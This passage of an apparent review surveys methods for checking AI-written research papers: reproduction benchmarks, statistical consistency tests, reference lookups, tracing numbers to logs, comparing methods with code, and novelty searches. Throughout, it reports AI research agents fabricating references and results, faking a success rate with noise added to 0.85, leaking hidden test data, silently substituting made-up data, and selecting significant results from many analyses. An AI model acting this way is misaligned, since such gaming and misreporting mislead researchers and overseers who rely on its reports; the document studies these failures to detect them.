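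In 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but did not reproduce the published number. Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was a subtle error by the agent, random variation, different hardware or a mistake in the paper. Nobody did the manual reproductions needed to find out.

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest procedure of these benchmarks. It covers 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. An agent gets a paper, a task description and the field's scientific software, and has to build the experiment itself. Afterwards, the evaluator deletes every output file, copies only the agent's code and inputs into a fresh environment, disconnects the internet and reruns everything. Only files produced by this second run count as evidence. The agent may use its written report to point to evidence, but the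 report itself earns no credit.

Deleting the outputs prevents the simplest kind of copying, but an agent could still write the published number directly into its code. PaperBenchX therefore also requires the raw output behind each reported number and the analysis that derives the number from it.

The score for each task is a weighted average over criteria that experts wrote in advance, and a score above 90% counts as a full reproduction. The best of ten configurations, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59% and fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks (14%). On 71 of the tasks, no configuration scored above 90%. On average, the agents earned 63% of the credit for setting up the right model and 62% for running it, but only 43% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim.

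In one task, about a component that couples light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulations but 42% for validation, because the simulated device transmitted far too little light in one polarization. Checking only whether the code ran would have missed this problem.

These scores come partly from a program that checks units, file formats and numerical tolerances, and partly from a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that judges the criteria requiring scientific interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the ten configurations compared, so it grades its own work. PaperBenchX doesn't show whether this affected the model's ranking.

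### The method section as a specification

The graders in PaperBenchX give no credit for the agent's report, but the agent still needs the original paper, which describes the shape of the antenna, the material and the test conditions. The method section is a specification for anyone rebuilding a study, and if the section leaves something out, the agent has to guess.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested how well two coding agents could reproduce 72 coefficients from a social-science paper when given different amounts of information. The method section alone was enough for the agents to reliably recover the paper's main conclusions, but they also needed the original code to match the published numbers perfectly.

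An agent can also fail to follow the specification. In one case from *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), the original analysis estimated how much of an effect worked through an intermediate variable. The agent replaced this calculation with a simple difference between two coefficients. Code like this runs without an error message, so someone who checked only whether it produced a number would not notice the substitution.

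In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.4 rebuilt the work in four papers from their text, without the authors' code. It did this three times for each paper and matched all of its targets every time. But the number of targets varied between runs on the same paper, from 8 to 25 in one case, so the runs didn't all test the same results. Four papers are also too few to show how often such attempts would succeed.

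A checker may need the paper's text even when the code has been released, because the code may not do what the authors intended. In one case Artisan encountered, a paper's table reported p-values adjusted for the number of tests, but the released code saved the values before adjusting them. Artisan's first script therefore gave the wrong numbers, and it passed only after the agent found that the paper used adjusted values and added the missing step. A checker with only the code could have reproduced the unadjusted values exactly and had no reason to suspect a problem.

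The graders also rely on the paper, but indirectly. For each task in PaperBenchX, an expert read the paper, chose a claim, decided which evidence would support it and built a working version of the experiment. Two other experts then reviewed the task. This took about ten hours per task, and more than 1,000 hours in total, before any agent's work could be graded without reading its report.

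## Matching a paper's numbers, methods and references to the record

Rebuilding an experiment can take days, but checking whether a paper agrees with existing records is often much faster. These records can be other numbers in the same paper, a database of publications, log files or the released code. Some checks need only a few digits from the page, while others need a person or a model that understands the whole method section.

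### Arithmetic on the printed statistics

In psychology, authors usually report a statistical test with a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value. The first two determine the p-value, so a program called statcheck can find these numbers in the text, recalculate each p-value and flag any that don't match. For example, it would flag "t(28) = 2.20, p = 0.01", because a t-statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.036. According to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), Nuijten and colleagues used statcheck in a 2016 study to recalculate about 250,000 p-values, and around half of the papers had one or more that didn't match.

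The GRIM test does something similar for averages. If 25 people each answer a question with a whole number, their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. It can be 3.44 or 3.48, but not 3.47. The test only works for small samples. With 100 people the mean can be any multiple of 0.01, so every mean printed to two decimals is possible.

Neither test requires knowing what the study was about. But a flagged number may be a typing error, and a checker can't tell from the arithmetic which of the printed numbers is wrong. Someone who invents plausible answers and calculates the statistics correctly will pass both tests. To catch that, a checker needs a record from outside the paper.

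### Looking up references

A reference is almost as easy to check, since a program can search publication databases for its title or identifier. Researchers at Columbia University did this for 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 probable fakes among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000 (CIDRAP, *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*). The share of papers with a fake reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

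Automated research systems can do far worse. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited 75 papers by five such systems, each of which wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions. The auditors' program looked up every reference in several academic databases, and a language model compared the results with the entry to catch invented descriptions attached to real identifiers. In DeepScientist's papers, 42 of 201 references (21%) were fake, and in AI-Researcher's, 21 of 222 (9%) were. Both systems let the model write references from memory, whereas the two systems with no fakes took their references from database searches.

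The remaining system, AutoResearchClaw, had three references counted as fake, all from the same entry. Its developers had listed a real 2013 paper under an informal title in a file of important works, and the system copied that entry into three papers. So a lookup can also fail because a real paper was cited under an informal title.

A successful lookup proves only that the cited work exists. A checker has to understand both the work and the sentence citing it to tell whether the work supports the sentence. Meng and colleagues did not include this check in their audit. Their system, ScientistOne, has a model compare its citations with the abstracts of the cited papers as it writes, but an abstract often omits the cited detail.

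### Tracing numbers to the files

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that searching an experiment's output files for the numbers in a paper's results section misses most of the unsupported ones. They studied a benchmark called Into the Unknown, in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent ones, and had people label 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A search for the value alone accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

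Their own checker also uses the words around the number. It collects every entry in the result files that rounds to the printed value and compares the entry's label and file name with the nearby words in the paper. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(c × u), where c is the number of content words around the claim and u is the number of different words in the two sets combined. If there are eight words around the claim and four in the label, with two shared, then u is 10 and the score is 2/√80, or about 0.22.

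A file full of similar labels could produce a high score by chance. The checker therefore repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 for 0.8749. It certifies the number only if the real value scores at least 0.12 and higher than every false value.

In one paper, an agent wrote that an entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the claim. Another agent reported that a model obtained 0.1000. This value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker didn't certify it. The human annotators agreed with both decisions.

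The annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified (92%). But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and the annotators could trace most of the others too. If a journal treated every uncertified number as false, it would reject more honest claims than dishonest ones. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the traceable numbers, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

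*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) avoids the search by making the AI agent that writes the paper declare where each number comes from. Whenever the agent adds or changes a number, it must also write a recipe, a few lines of code that calculate the unrounded value from the raw data. The checker runs the recipe and passes the number if the result rounds to the printed value. The recipe has to read data files that existed before the writing began, and it may not contain the printed number, so the agent can't just type in the answer.

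The test covered 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers. Two independent AI audits agreed that 13 of them were wrong. Rerunning the recipes caught 12 of the 13, whereas looking up stored values caught one. The lookup did badly because the agents were mostly calculating new results, which weren't in any file yet. Both methods also flagged roughly one in eight of the correct numbers. The errors were small and plausible. One agent printed a difference of 48 episodes out of 200 as 48 percentage points, when it should have been 24.

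People who recalculated some of the numbers by hand found two errors that the recipes had missed. In both cases the recipe calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. One recipe counted 14 data series, but the sentence referred to distinct series, and there were only 12 of those because two were variants of others. Someone who checks the code without reading the sentence can't find this kind of mistake.

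The timing of the check also matters. Nguyen and Bagci planted up to six errors in each of 24 papers and had an agent revise them. When the check was optional for the agent, about three errors per paper remained, roughly the same as with no check. When the check ran automatically after every edit, no errors remained, even if the researchers had told the agent not to weaken the paper's headline results.

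*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed rules that need no recipe and no language model. The rules flag decimals that aren't in the logs, flipped signs and code that prints results typed in by hand. Seven of the 16 research folders tested had a serious defect, and the rules blocked five of those seven. They blocked one of the five by luck, because they flagged figures the agent had converted into different units, not the folder's wrong total. They missed a script that divided by the wrong sample size and a conclusion that went beyond the results.

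The rules also blocked two of the nine sound folders. In one, the report described a result as 1.4598 percentage points "below" another, and the log recorded it as −1.4598. The rule treated this as a mismatch because it didn't account for the word "below". OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could read the reports and the code, judged all 16 folders correctly. The test was small, and Yang and colleagues had seen these folders before they finished writing their rules, so the rules might catch fewer problems in other folders.

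### Rerunning the code when the logs don't settle it

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues use a coding agent for the whole comparison. The agent extracts every numerical result from a paper and checks the code and stored logs for anything that contradicts it. If these are inconclusive, it runs the code. It then labels each result as verified, unverifiable or fabricated. The "fabricated" label covers any mismatch between the paper and the data, code or results, intentional or not.

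Across 144 AI-written papers, the agent examined 6,978 claims. It verified 50%, judged 21% fabricated and couldn't settle 29%. In 206 cases the reported result itself was wrong, and 86% of these results contradicted logs or other files that the system had already stored. A checker could have found those errors without running anything. In one paper, the system reported a difference of about 10 percentage points where its own results file had 2.2.

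Six AI researchers examined the alleged fabrications in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of 144. They didn't look for fabrications that the agent had missed, but there were probably many. When Chen and colleagues had Codex check the same papers, it made more false accusations, but the researchers confirmed 270 of its findings. The two agents may have divided the results into claims differently, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, the true rate is probably higher than 21%.

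In most of the fabrications (1,174 of 1,479), the experiment's code didn't do what the paper described. One paper defined its success rate as the share of episodes in which an AI agent reached its goal. But its evaluation script added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, and the paper reported 85.5%. Searching the output files wouldn't have exposed this, because the script did produce such numbers.

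### Comparing the method section with the code

To notice that a script does not really measure success, a checker has to know what the script should have measured. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, tested how well language models can compare a paper's description of its method with the code. They define a discrepancy as a meaningful conflict between the published method and its implementation. The code may do something different from what the paper describes, lack a step that the paper describes, or contain an important step that the paper omits.

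One example in a paper is a neural network layer that multiplies a signal by one learned value and adds another. The code first squeezes both values into the range from 0 to 1, so the multiplication can only shrink the signal. The program runs normally, and someone who reads only the code has no reason to think anything is wrong.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych don't count ordinary bugs as mismatches between a paper and its code, since a bug isn't a disagreement about the method. They also don't count default settings that a user can change to match the paper. Code can therefore match a paper by their definition and still give wrong results.

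Researchers collected 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code from GitHub complaints and from reports by people who had tried to reproduce the papers. They had GPT-5 create another 543 by altering code. They then gave each of 22 models a paper with its code and asked it to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real ones (46.7%). Models had particular trouble with steps that the paper omits, which makes sense because the text contains no cue to look for them.

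Newer models probably do better. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which helped to confirm the 92 cases when shown the original complaints, found fewer than half of the cases without them. Recognising a discrepancy that somebody has pointed out seems to be much easier for a model than finding one in a long paper and tens of thousands of words of code.

### The audit of five research systems

Besides looking up references, Meng and colleagues ran three checks on their 75 papers. To verify scores, they reran each submitted program on the benchmark's official evaluator and compared the result with the score in the paper. They allowed a difference of 1%, or more if the evaluator's own results varied from run to run. Language models judged whether the code broke the rules of the task, for example by containing answers to known test cases, and whether the method section described the code. Meng and colleagues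 asked the models each of these two questions several times and took the majority answer.

| System | Score verified | Broke the task's rules | Fake references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
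| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score column covers only 12 papers per system because the scores for one task depend on the speed of the hardware.

For two of the systems, the auditors could verify only 42% of the scores, though the others weren't necessarily invented. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed when the auditors ran them because they needed helper files that the system hadn't submitted. Sakana's system more often reported a score from the wrong experiment. One of its papers gave a score of 25.39, which came from a side experiment, while the submitted program scored 22.79.

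AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark scored from 0 to 1. It had made up its own measure and presented it as the benchmark's. The paper used this measure consistently, so the text gave little sign of a problem.

Among the four systems other than ScientistOne, the share of papers whose method section matched the code ranged from 20% to 80%. AutoResearchClaw had the lowest share because the agent that writes its papers never sees how the program works. One of its papers described a fast way to estimate costs and a compact encoding of conflicts between transactions. The program had neither and ran the full simulation at every step. Yet the reported score was within about 3% of the rerun's score, so someone who checked only the score would have found almost nothing wrong.

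ScientistOne did best on the audit overall, but the auditors built it. Before it finishes a paper, it checks the claims against the logs, code and bibliography, so its designers had prepared it for this kind of audit. The auditors also adapted the other four systems to the benchmark. They acknowledge that Sakana's system was a poor fit, and advise against comparing it with the others on rule-breaking or on whether the method matches the code.

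The vote on rule-breaking also happened to favour ScientistOne. One task asked for a better arrangement of the columns in a table. Three systems, including ScientistOne, moved values into the wrong columns, which the evaluator didn't notice. The audit counted a violation only if at least three of the five judgments found one. AI-Researcher's paper reached that threshold, but DeepScientist's got two votes and ScientistOne's got one. ScientistOne's perfect record on rule-breaking therefore includes a paper with the same fault that lost AI-Researcher a point.

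The failures the audit reported are more reliable than the ranking. People confirmed every failure on scores, rules and references, and a sample of the judgments about methods. Meng and colleagues didn't estimate how many failures they missed, but expect the true rates to be higher.

### Faithful reports of weak experiments

FARS, the system that produced 166 papers in its first public run, does well on these checks. Chen and colleagues found mismatches in 0.4% of the claims in 30 FARS papers, compared with 54% for the worst system they tested, though three of the 30 papers had at least one mismatch. The design of FARS probably helps. Tang and colleagues worried that an agent in charge of both the experiment and the report could depart from the plan unnoticed, so they had a separate program hand out the experiments one at a time, check that each had produced the expected output, and save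 the results for the agent that writes the paper.

The volunteers who reviewed FARS papers still found recurring faults. Some concerned integrity, but others were narrow experiments and weak methods, which accurate reporting can't fix.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 39 computer science papers each, and examined every paper together with its code and logs. The results or settings in the paper disagreed with the files in 77% of the papers by Kimi Code, 31% of those by Claude Code and 5% of those by Codex. The corresponding rates for fake references were 72%, 36% and 8%. The developers have since replaced the models these agents used, so the rates may be out of date.

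Codex reported its work the most faithfully by far, but 41% of its papers rested on too little evidence, such as one small dataset or a single random seed. Claude Code, which misreported six times as often, had this problem in 26% of its papers. Codex often described its studies honestly as pilots, but that didn't make the evidence any stronger. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

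If every number, reference and method in a paper matches the record, the paper accurately reports what somebody ran. The experiment may still be bad, and the paper may leave out failed attempts. The script with the wrong sample size that Yang and colleagues found in one of their folders ran without an error message. It saved the wrong values, and the agent copied them correctly into its report.

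## Design faults that do not stop the code from running

The code for a badly designed experiment can run without errors. To find a design fault, a checker has to find out what the experiment compared, and sometimes what else the researchers tried.

### Where each fault shows

Five such faults are common in studies that test computational methods:

| Fault | What a checker needs to see it | How the check goes |
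|---|---|---|
| Test data leaks into training or tuning | Code, plus the execution trace if someone tuned by hand | Look for shared examples; count how often anyone scored a setting on the test set |
| The baseline is unfair | Code and logs, plus some knowledge of the field | Compare the inputs and tuning each method got; ask what the baseline normally achieves |
| The metric doesn't measure what the study claims | The research question | Ask whether a good score would answer it |
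| The benchmarks are convenient ones | Knowledge of the alternatives | Ask which benchmarks the study left out, and whether they are harder |
| The report gives only the best of many runs | The execution trace | Count the runs |

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on 100 research tasks and collected real cases of failure. In one case of leakage, an agent had to set a threshold for each of its classifiers. Its script sent candidate thresholds to the service that scored the hidden test, over 128 calls, and kept the ones that scored best. A reviewer can detect this leakage by reading only the script.

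Another agent reported that a simple forecasting model had an average error of 6%, against 49% for a neural network. But it had given the recent values of the quantity being forecast only to the simple model, as noted in a code comment. The agent itself found that the value from one hour earlier was the most useful input. In a third study, the neural network had barely learned anything, but a reader can tell this from the logs only by knowing how well such networks usually do. That agent wrote in its review section that the main finding was "uninterpretable", yet still opened the abstract with it.

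The choice of metric is harder to check from files. One agent reported a "9.8× improvement" in a program that finds objects in images. The score had risen from 0.015 to 0.15 out of 1. The ratio is correct, but a usable detector needs well over 0.5, so neither version is usable. To spot this fault, a checker has to know that the research question was whether the new method improves detection in practice.

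### One result out of twenty

Suppose a team makes 20 independent comparisons between methods that don't differ. Each comparison has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. The chance that none does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 64%. The team gets one, with p = 0.03, and writes a paper about it.

The final script gives p = 0.03 every time it runs, the data are real, and the method section matches the code. Only the record of the other 19 comparisons reveals the fault, and a checker needs that record to correct for it. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, here 20, which gives 0.6 and leaves no evidence of a difference.

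AI agents make this kind of search very easy. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The request invites selection, so the rates for ordinary requests may be lower. Some agents corrected for multiple comparisons, but this didn't solve the problem because they chose which comparisons to count after looking at the data.

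Gunsilius and colleagues also found a way to detect selection by replaying the agent. They run its finished analysis on many random subsets of the data and sort the subsets into two groups: those where the p-value is at least as low as the reported one, and the rest. Then they reset the agent, give it subsets from each group with the original prompt, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again. An agent that ignores the results should choose it equally often in both groups. If the reported p-value is u, and the agent repeats its choice on a share a of the favourable subsets and a share b of the others, the corrected p-value is

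ua / (ua + (1 − u)b).

For example, with u = 0.03, a = 60% and b = 20%, the corrected value is 0.018/0.212, or about 0.085, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to about 5%, the rate a valid test should have.

This check needs the agent, its prompt, the data and the code, but not the agent's explanation of why it chose the analysis, which can mislead. On a dataset about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant as when it was not. The method works only if the agent returns to the same analysis fairly often, which is unlikely after a request like "find me something interesting". It also can't correct for a person who rewrites the prompt after seeing the results.

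Reviewers who see only the reported analysis will usually miss that it was selected from many. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent logged 100 analyses and reported one. Agents with opposing beliefs reported different and often opposite results, and on the immigration question they did so even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined (78%).

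In the logs, agents with opposing beliefs began with nearly identical results, diverged as they tried more analyses, and then selected results to report that suited their beliefs better than their average late attempt did. Miao and colleagues used such logs to define an m-value, which is twice the share of acceptable analyses that give a result at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction. It resembles SCORE's robustness checks, but uses thousands of analyses by agents instead of a handful by people. An analysis with a small m-value is unusual but not necessarily wrong, since it may be the only one that handles the data properly.

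Professional experimenters also ask agents for this kind of help. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent for tests that compare two versions of a product. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended removing readings from unfavourable days. The team now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods and for exclusions added after the fact. In studies of AI models, the rule for repeating failed queries can also introduce selection. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists this rule among the choices that can bias a result, and the code may be enough to reveal the problem.

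Selective choice of analyses sometimes affects only the conclusion. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, researchers told two agents to look for defensible analyses that supported a hypothesis. The estimates hardly changed, but one agent changed its verdict, which a checker who looked only at the numbers would have missed.

### Two research systems from 2025

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for all of the five faults except unfair baselines. The AI Scientist v2 is the Sakana system that Meng and colleagues later audited. They invented a task so that neither system could rely on memory. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might accept only sequences with exactly three triangles and a red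 symbol in fourth place.

In a test of benchmark choice, each system had to pick 4 of 20 datasets. The datasets had random names and were listed in shuffled order, along with the best previous score on each, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, so the scores had little effect on its choices. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the prompt left out the previous scores, that share fell to 18%, about what random choice would give.

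A test for leakage flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a classifier that has learned the rule perfectly will disagree with the flipped labels, so a score without leakage can't go much above 80% or 70%. Each system was run 20 times, and no leakage was found. Five runs of The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit, three of them with a score of 100%, but this was because the system had swapped the test data for a smaller sample or for data it had made up. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and didn't mention it in its papers. The test would miss any leakage that left the score under the limit, and seven of Agent Laboratory's runs scored below 54%, hardly better than guessing.

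Luo and colleagues supplied two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many colours, and the researchers flipped labels so that one measure would be lower. Neither system consistently reported the more flattering measure, so their choices were arbitrary rather than cherry-picked. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, even when it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead, some of which it invented.

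The systems did much worse on selection. Both score their own experiments to decide which to pursue or report, and the scoring step has access to the test results. The researchers took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. (Validation data are used to choose between models, so that the test data can stay unused until the end.) A sound system would have made the same choices. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the best training and validation scores 31.5% of the time, down from 82%, and the experiment with the worst 49% of the time, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory chose the best 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%, and the worst 10% of the time, up from 1%.

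This fault arises because the systems' designers gave the scoring step access to the test results, so a better language model wouldn't necessarily fix it. The designers could fix it by withholding those results until the system has made its choice.

### Finding the faults with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a checker could find the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had it. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every project from the paper alone, and again from the paper, logs and code. Its accuracy was 51% with the paper alone, close to chance, and 74% with all three. Accuracy rose most for leakage, from 45.5% to 80%. Selection remained the hardest to detect, at 70%.

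Part of the gap may come from how the researchers built the test. The systems had produced few or no natural cases of leakage and metric misuse, so the researchers planted them. They planted leakage by changing the code and the logs, which may have left no clue in the paper for the model to find.

With an accuracy of 74%, the model would also raise mostly false alarms if faults were uncommon. Given the logs and code, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones. If only one project in ten had a given fault, a checker with these rates would flag about 35 of every 100 projects, and only about 8 of those would be faulty. That might be acceptable for deciding which projects a person should examine, but not for rejecting papers.

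In a test by Fei and colleagues on 50 expert-labelled runs, an agent that could open files and run code found 81% of the problems the experts had found, while a model that read only the transcript in a single pass found 64%. The agent also had a detailed rubric and far more time, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

### Newer models

Newer models seem to avoid the best-known faults, at least in short tasks. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three tasks for each of 11 kinds of misconduct or error, which gave 21 runs per kind. No model peeked at test data or cherry-picked metrics, and only one chose convenient benchmarks. But 11 of the 21 runs on causal reasoning had problems, usually because the model treated a correlation as a cause. The benchmark does not test for reporting the best of many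 runs, which was the clearest fault in the 2025 systems.

The researchers labelled these runs by hand because a language model with their checklists was right less than 85% of the time. They conclude that a report's text isn't enough to detect misconduct reliably. That may be true, but the model also fell short with the full execution trace.

Results were much worse on the longer tasks that Fei and colleagues set. They ran eight combinations of model and agent software, with Claude Opus 4.8 among the models, on all 100 tasks. Their judging agent found a metric that didn't fit the research objective in 68% of the 800 runs. It found circular validation, such as testing a method on synthetic data built from the method's own assumptions, in 69%, and exaggerated findings or hidden negative results in 78%.

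The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because SciIntegrity-Bench supplied the metrics and tested whether models would report them fairly, whereas most agents in the longer tasks had to choose their own. Choosing a suitable metric takes more understanding of the problem than reporting a given one honestly.

The high rates may also be inflated. The judging agent normally had to list at least 28 problems per run, and had to try again if it listed fewer. About 85% of its labels agreed with the experts' on the 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues don't report the agreement for each kind of fault. In one of their examples of a badly chosen metric, the agent being judged used a different measure from the original paper, which it hadn't seen, so it may have been addressing a different question.

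### Causes missing from the files

In one of the causal tasks in SciIntegrity-Bench, a chain of shops sets each shop's monthly advertising budget as a fixed share of its sales in the previous month. A shop that is doing well therefore gets more advertising, and will probably keep doing well whether or not the advertising helps. Gemini 3.1 Pro noted the problem in a code comment, then ran an ordinary regression anyway. It reported that each extra dollar of advertising brought in about 12 dollars of sales, a return of about 1,099%.

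A checker could catch this from the files. The task description states the budget rule, and the spending figures follow the previous month's sales so closely that someone could work out the rule from the data.

Now suppose that head office gives more advertising money to the shops with the best managers, and nobody has recorded how good the managers are. Shops with more advertising would again sell more, and adjusting for recorded variables, such as local population and number of competitors, wouldn't remove the effect of good management. Other analysts with the same data could well reach the same wrong answer, and so could a team that collected new data from the same chain. The execution trace would show a careful analysis with no abandoned attempts.

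Someone who knows how the company sets its budgets might think to ask about the managers. Otherwise the company would have to run an experiment assigning advertising budgets to shops at random, so that good managers no longer tend to get larger ones.

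## Novelty and the search for earlier work

Whether a finding is new depends on what was already known at the time, so a study's files alone cannot show that its findings are new. Suppose one team writes a program in 1995, and another team, unaware of the first, writes the same program in 2026 and gets the same result. Their files may be identical apart from the dates, but only the 1995 team found something new.

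*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) describes judging novelty as comparing an idea with existing work to find meaningful differences. An idea made entirely of old parts can still be novel if nobody has combined them before or applied them to the same problem. Finding each part in some earlier paper therefore doesn't show that the whole idea is known.

### The steps of a novelty check

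An automated novelty check involves stating the contribution, retrieving earlier documents that might contain it, judging whether any of them describes the same idea, and comparing the dates.

The statement of a paper's contribution has to come from its text. *NovBench* (2026), a test of how well language models assess novelty, takes it from the introduction, where authors describe their contributions most explicitly. The novelty assessment tool presented in *NoveltyScope* (2026) extracts the paper's core task and at most two claimed contributions, so it won't detect that a third contribution is old.

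Code is a poor substitute for this statement. One team might write a method in Python as a matrix calculation and another in C++ as a loop over pairs, and the two programs would share no lines even though the idea is the same. Conversely, the same few lines of regression code can estimate the effect of schooling on income or of rainfall on wheat yields.

The program then searches for candidates. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes a typical version, in which a language model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and uses the results to write further queries. The program stops after ten rounds or when it has 100 papers, and keeps the ten that look most similar. Matching keywords isn't enough, since papers on the same task may use different methods, and papers with different vocabulary may describe much the same mechanism. NoveltyScope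 searches separately for the task and for the contributions, but only in a fixed local collection, so it misses any earlier work outside that collection.

Next, a language model compares the paper with each candidate. The model's explanation can sound plausible but misrepresent the earlier work, so NoveltyScope checks every quoted passage against the stored source.

It also matters how a program combines the comparisons. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, tests a reviewer's claims about novelty against earlier papers. For each claim it takes the top three candidates and calculates

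(s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃) / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃),

where s is how far a candidate supports the claim and r is how relevant it is. Suppose a reviewer writes that an idea is old. One of three equally relevant papers contains exactly that idea, which counts as 1, and the other two have no bearing on it, which counts as 0. The average is only a third, although the reviewer is right. PRISM averages the scores so that one false match can't do much damage, but one true match is enough to refute novelty.

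Finally, PRISM discards papers published after the submission year. This cutoff is rough, because a paper published in December can still count against one submitted in January of the same year.

### Correct proofs of solved problems

A mathematical result can pass the strictest test of correctness without being new. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved several problems posed by Paul Erdős, and another AI system, Aristotle, translated the proofs into Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of them, number 397, had already appeared in the 2012 test that selects China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean's kernel can't detect earlier work, just as it couldn't detect the missing credit in OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof.

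Erdős posed so many problems, in so many places, that mathematicians lost track of some of the answers. Thomas Bloom's website of these problems listed 1,105 at the end of October 2025, 685 of them as open. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list previously published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and notable partial progress on ten others. They add that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that somebody had already solved.

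Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia later worked on 700 problems that the site marked as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, reports that Aletheia addressed 13 of them, five with solutions that seem to be new and eight with solutions already in the literature. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the split as four and nine, and suggests that people had missed the existing solutions because the papers were in niche journals or hard to understand.

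A public wiki also records AI's contributions to these problems. *From Solvers to Research* counts 57 entries in which AI worked largely alone and nobody has found comparable literature, and 24 in which somebody found it afterwards. (A second count gives 61 and 25.) About 30% of the results that seemed new at first therefore had a precedent, and that share could rise if people find precedents for the others.

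### What an empty search is worth

A search can refute a claim of novelty by finding a single earlier document, but it cannot prove the claim. After AI solved Erdős problem 728, a forum participant called KoishiChan looked for an earlier solution and found none. KoishiChan had often found one for other problems that AI was supposed to have solved first. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as solved by AI with no earlier solution found, and adds that nobody can rule one out.

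An empty search is still evidence. Its strength depends on how many such claims are already known and how many of the known ones the search would find. Suppose that 30% are known, as on the wiki, and that a search finds 80% of those. For 100 claims, the results are:

| | Search finds an earlier version | Search finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| New | 0 | 70 | 70 |

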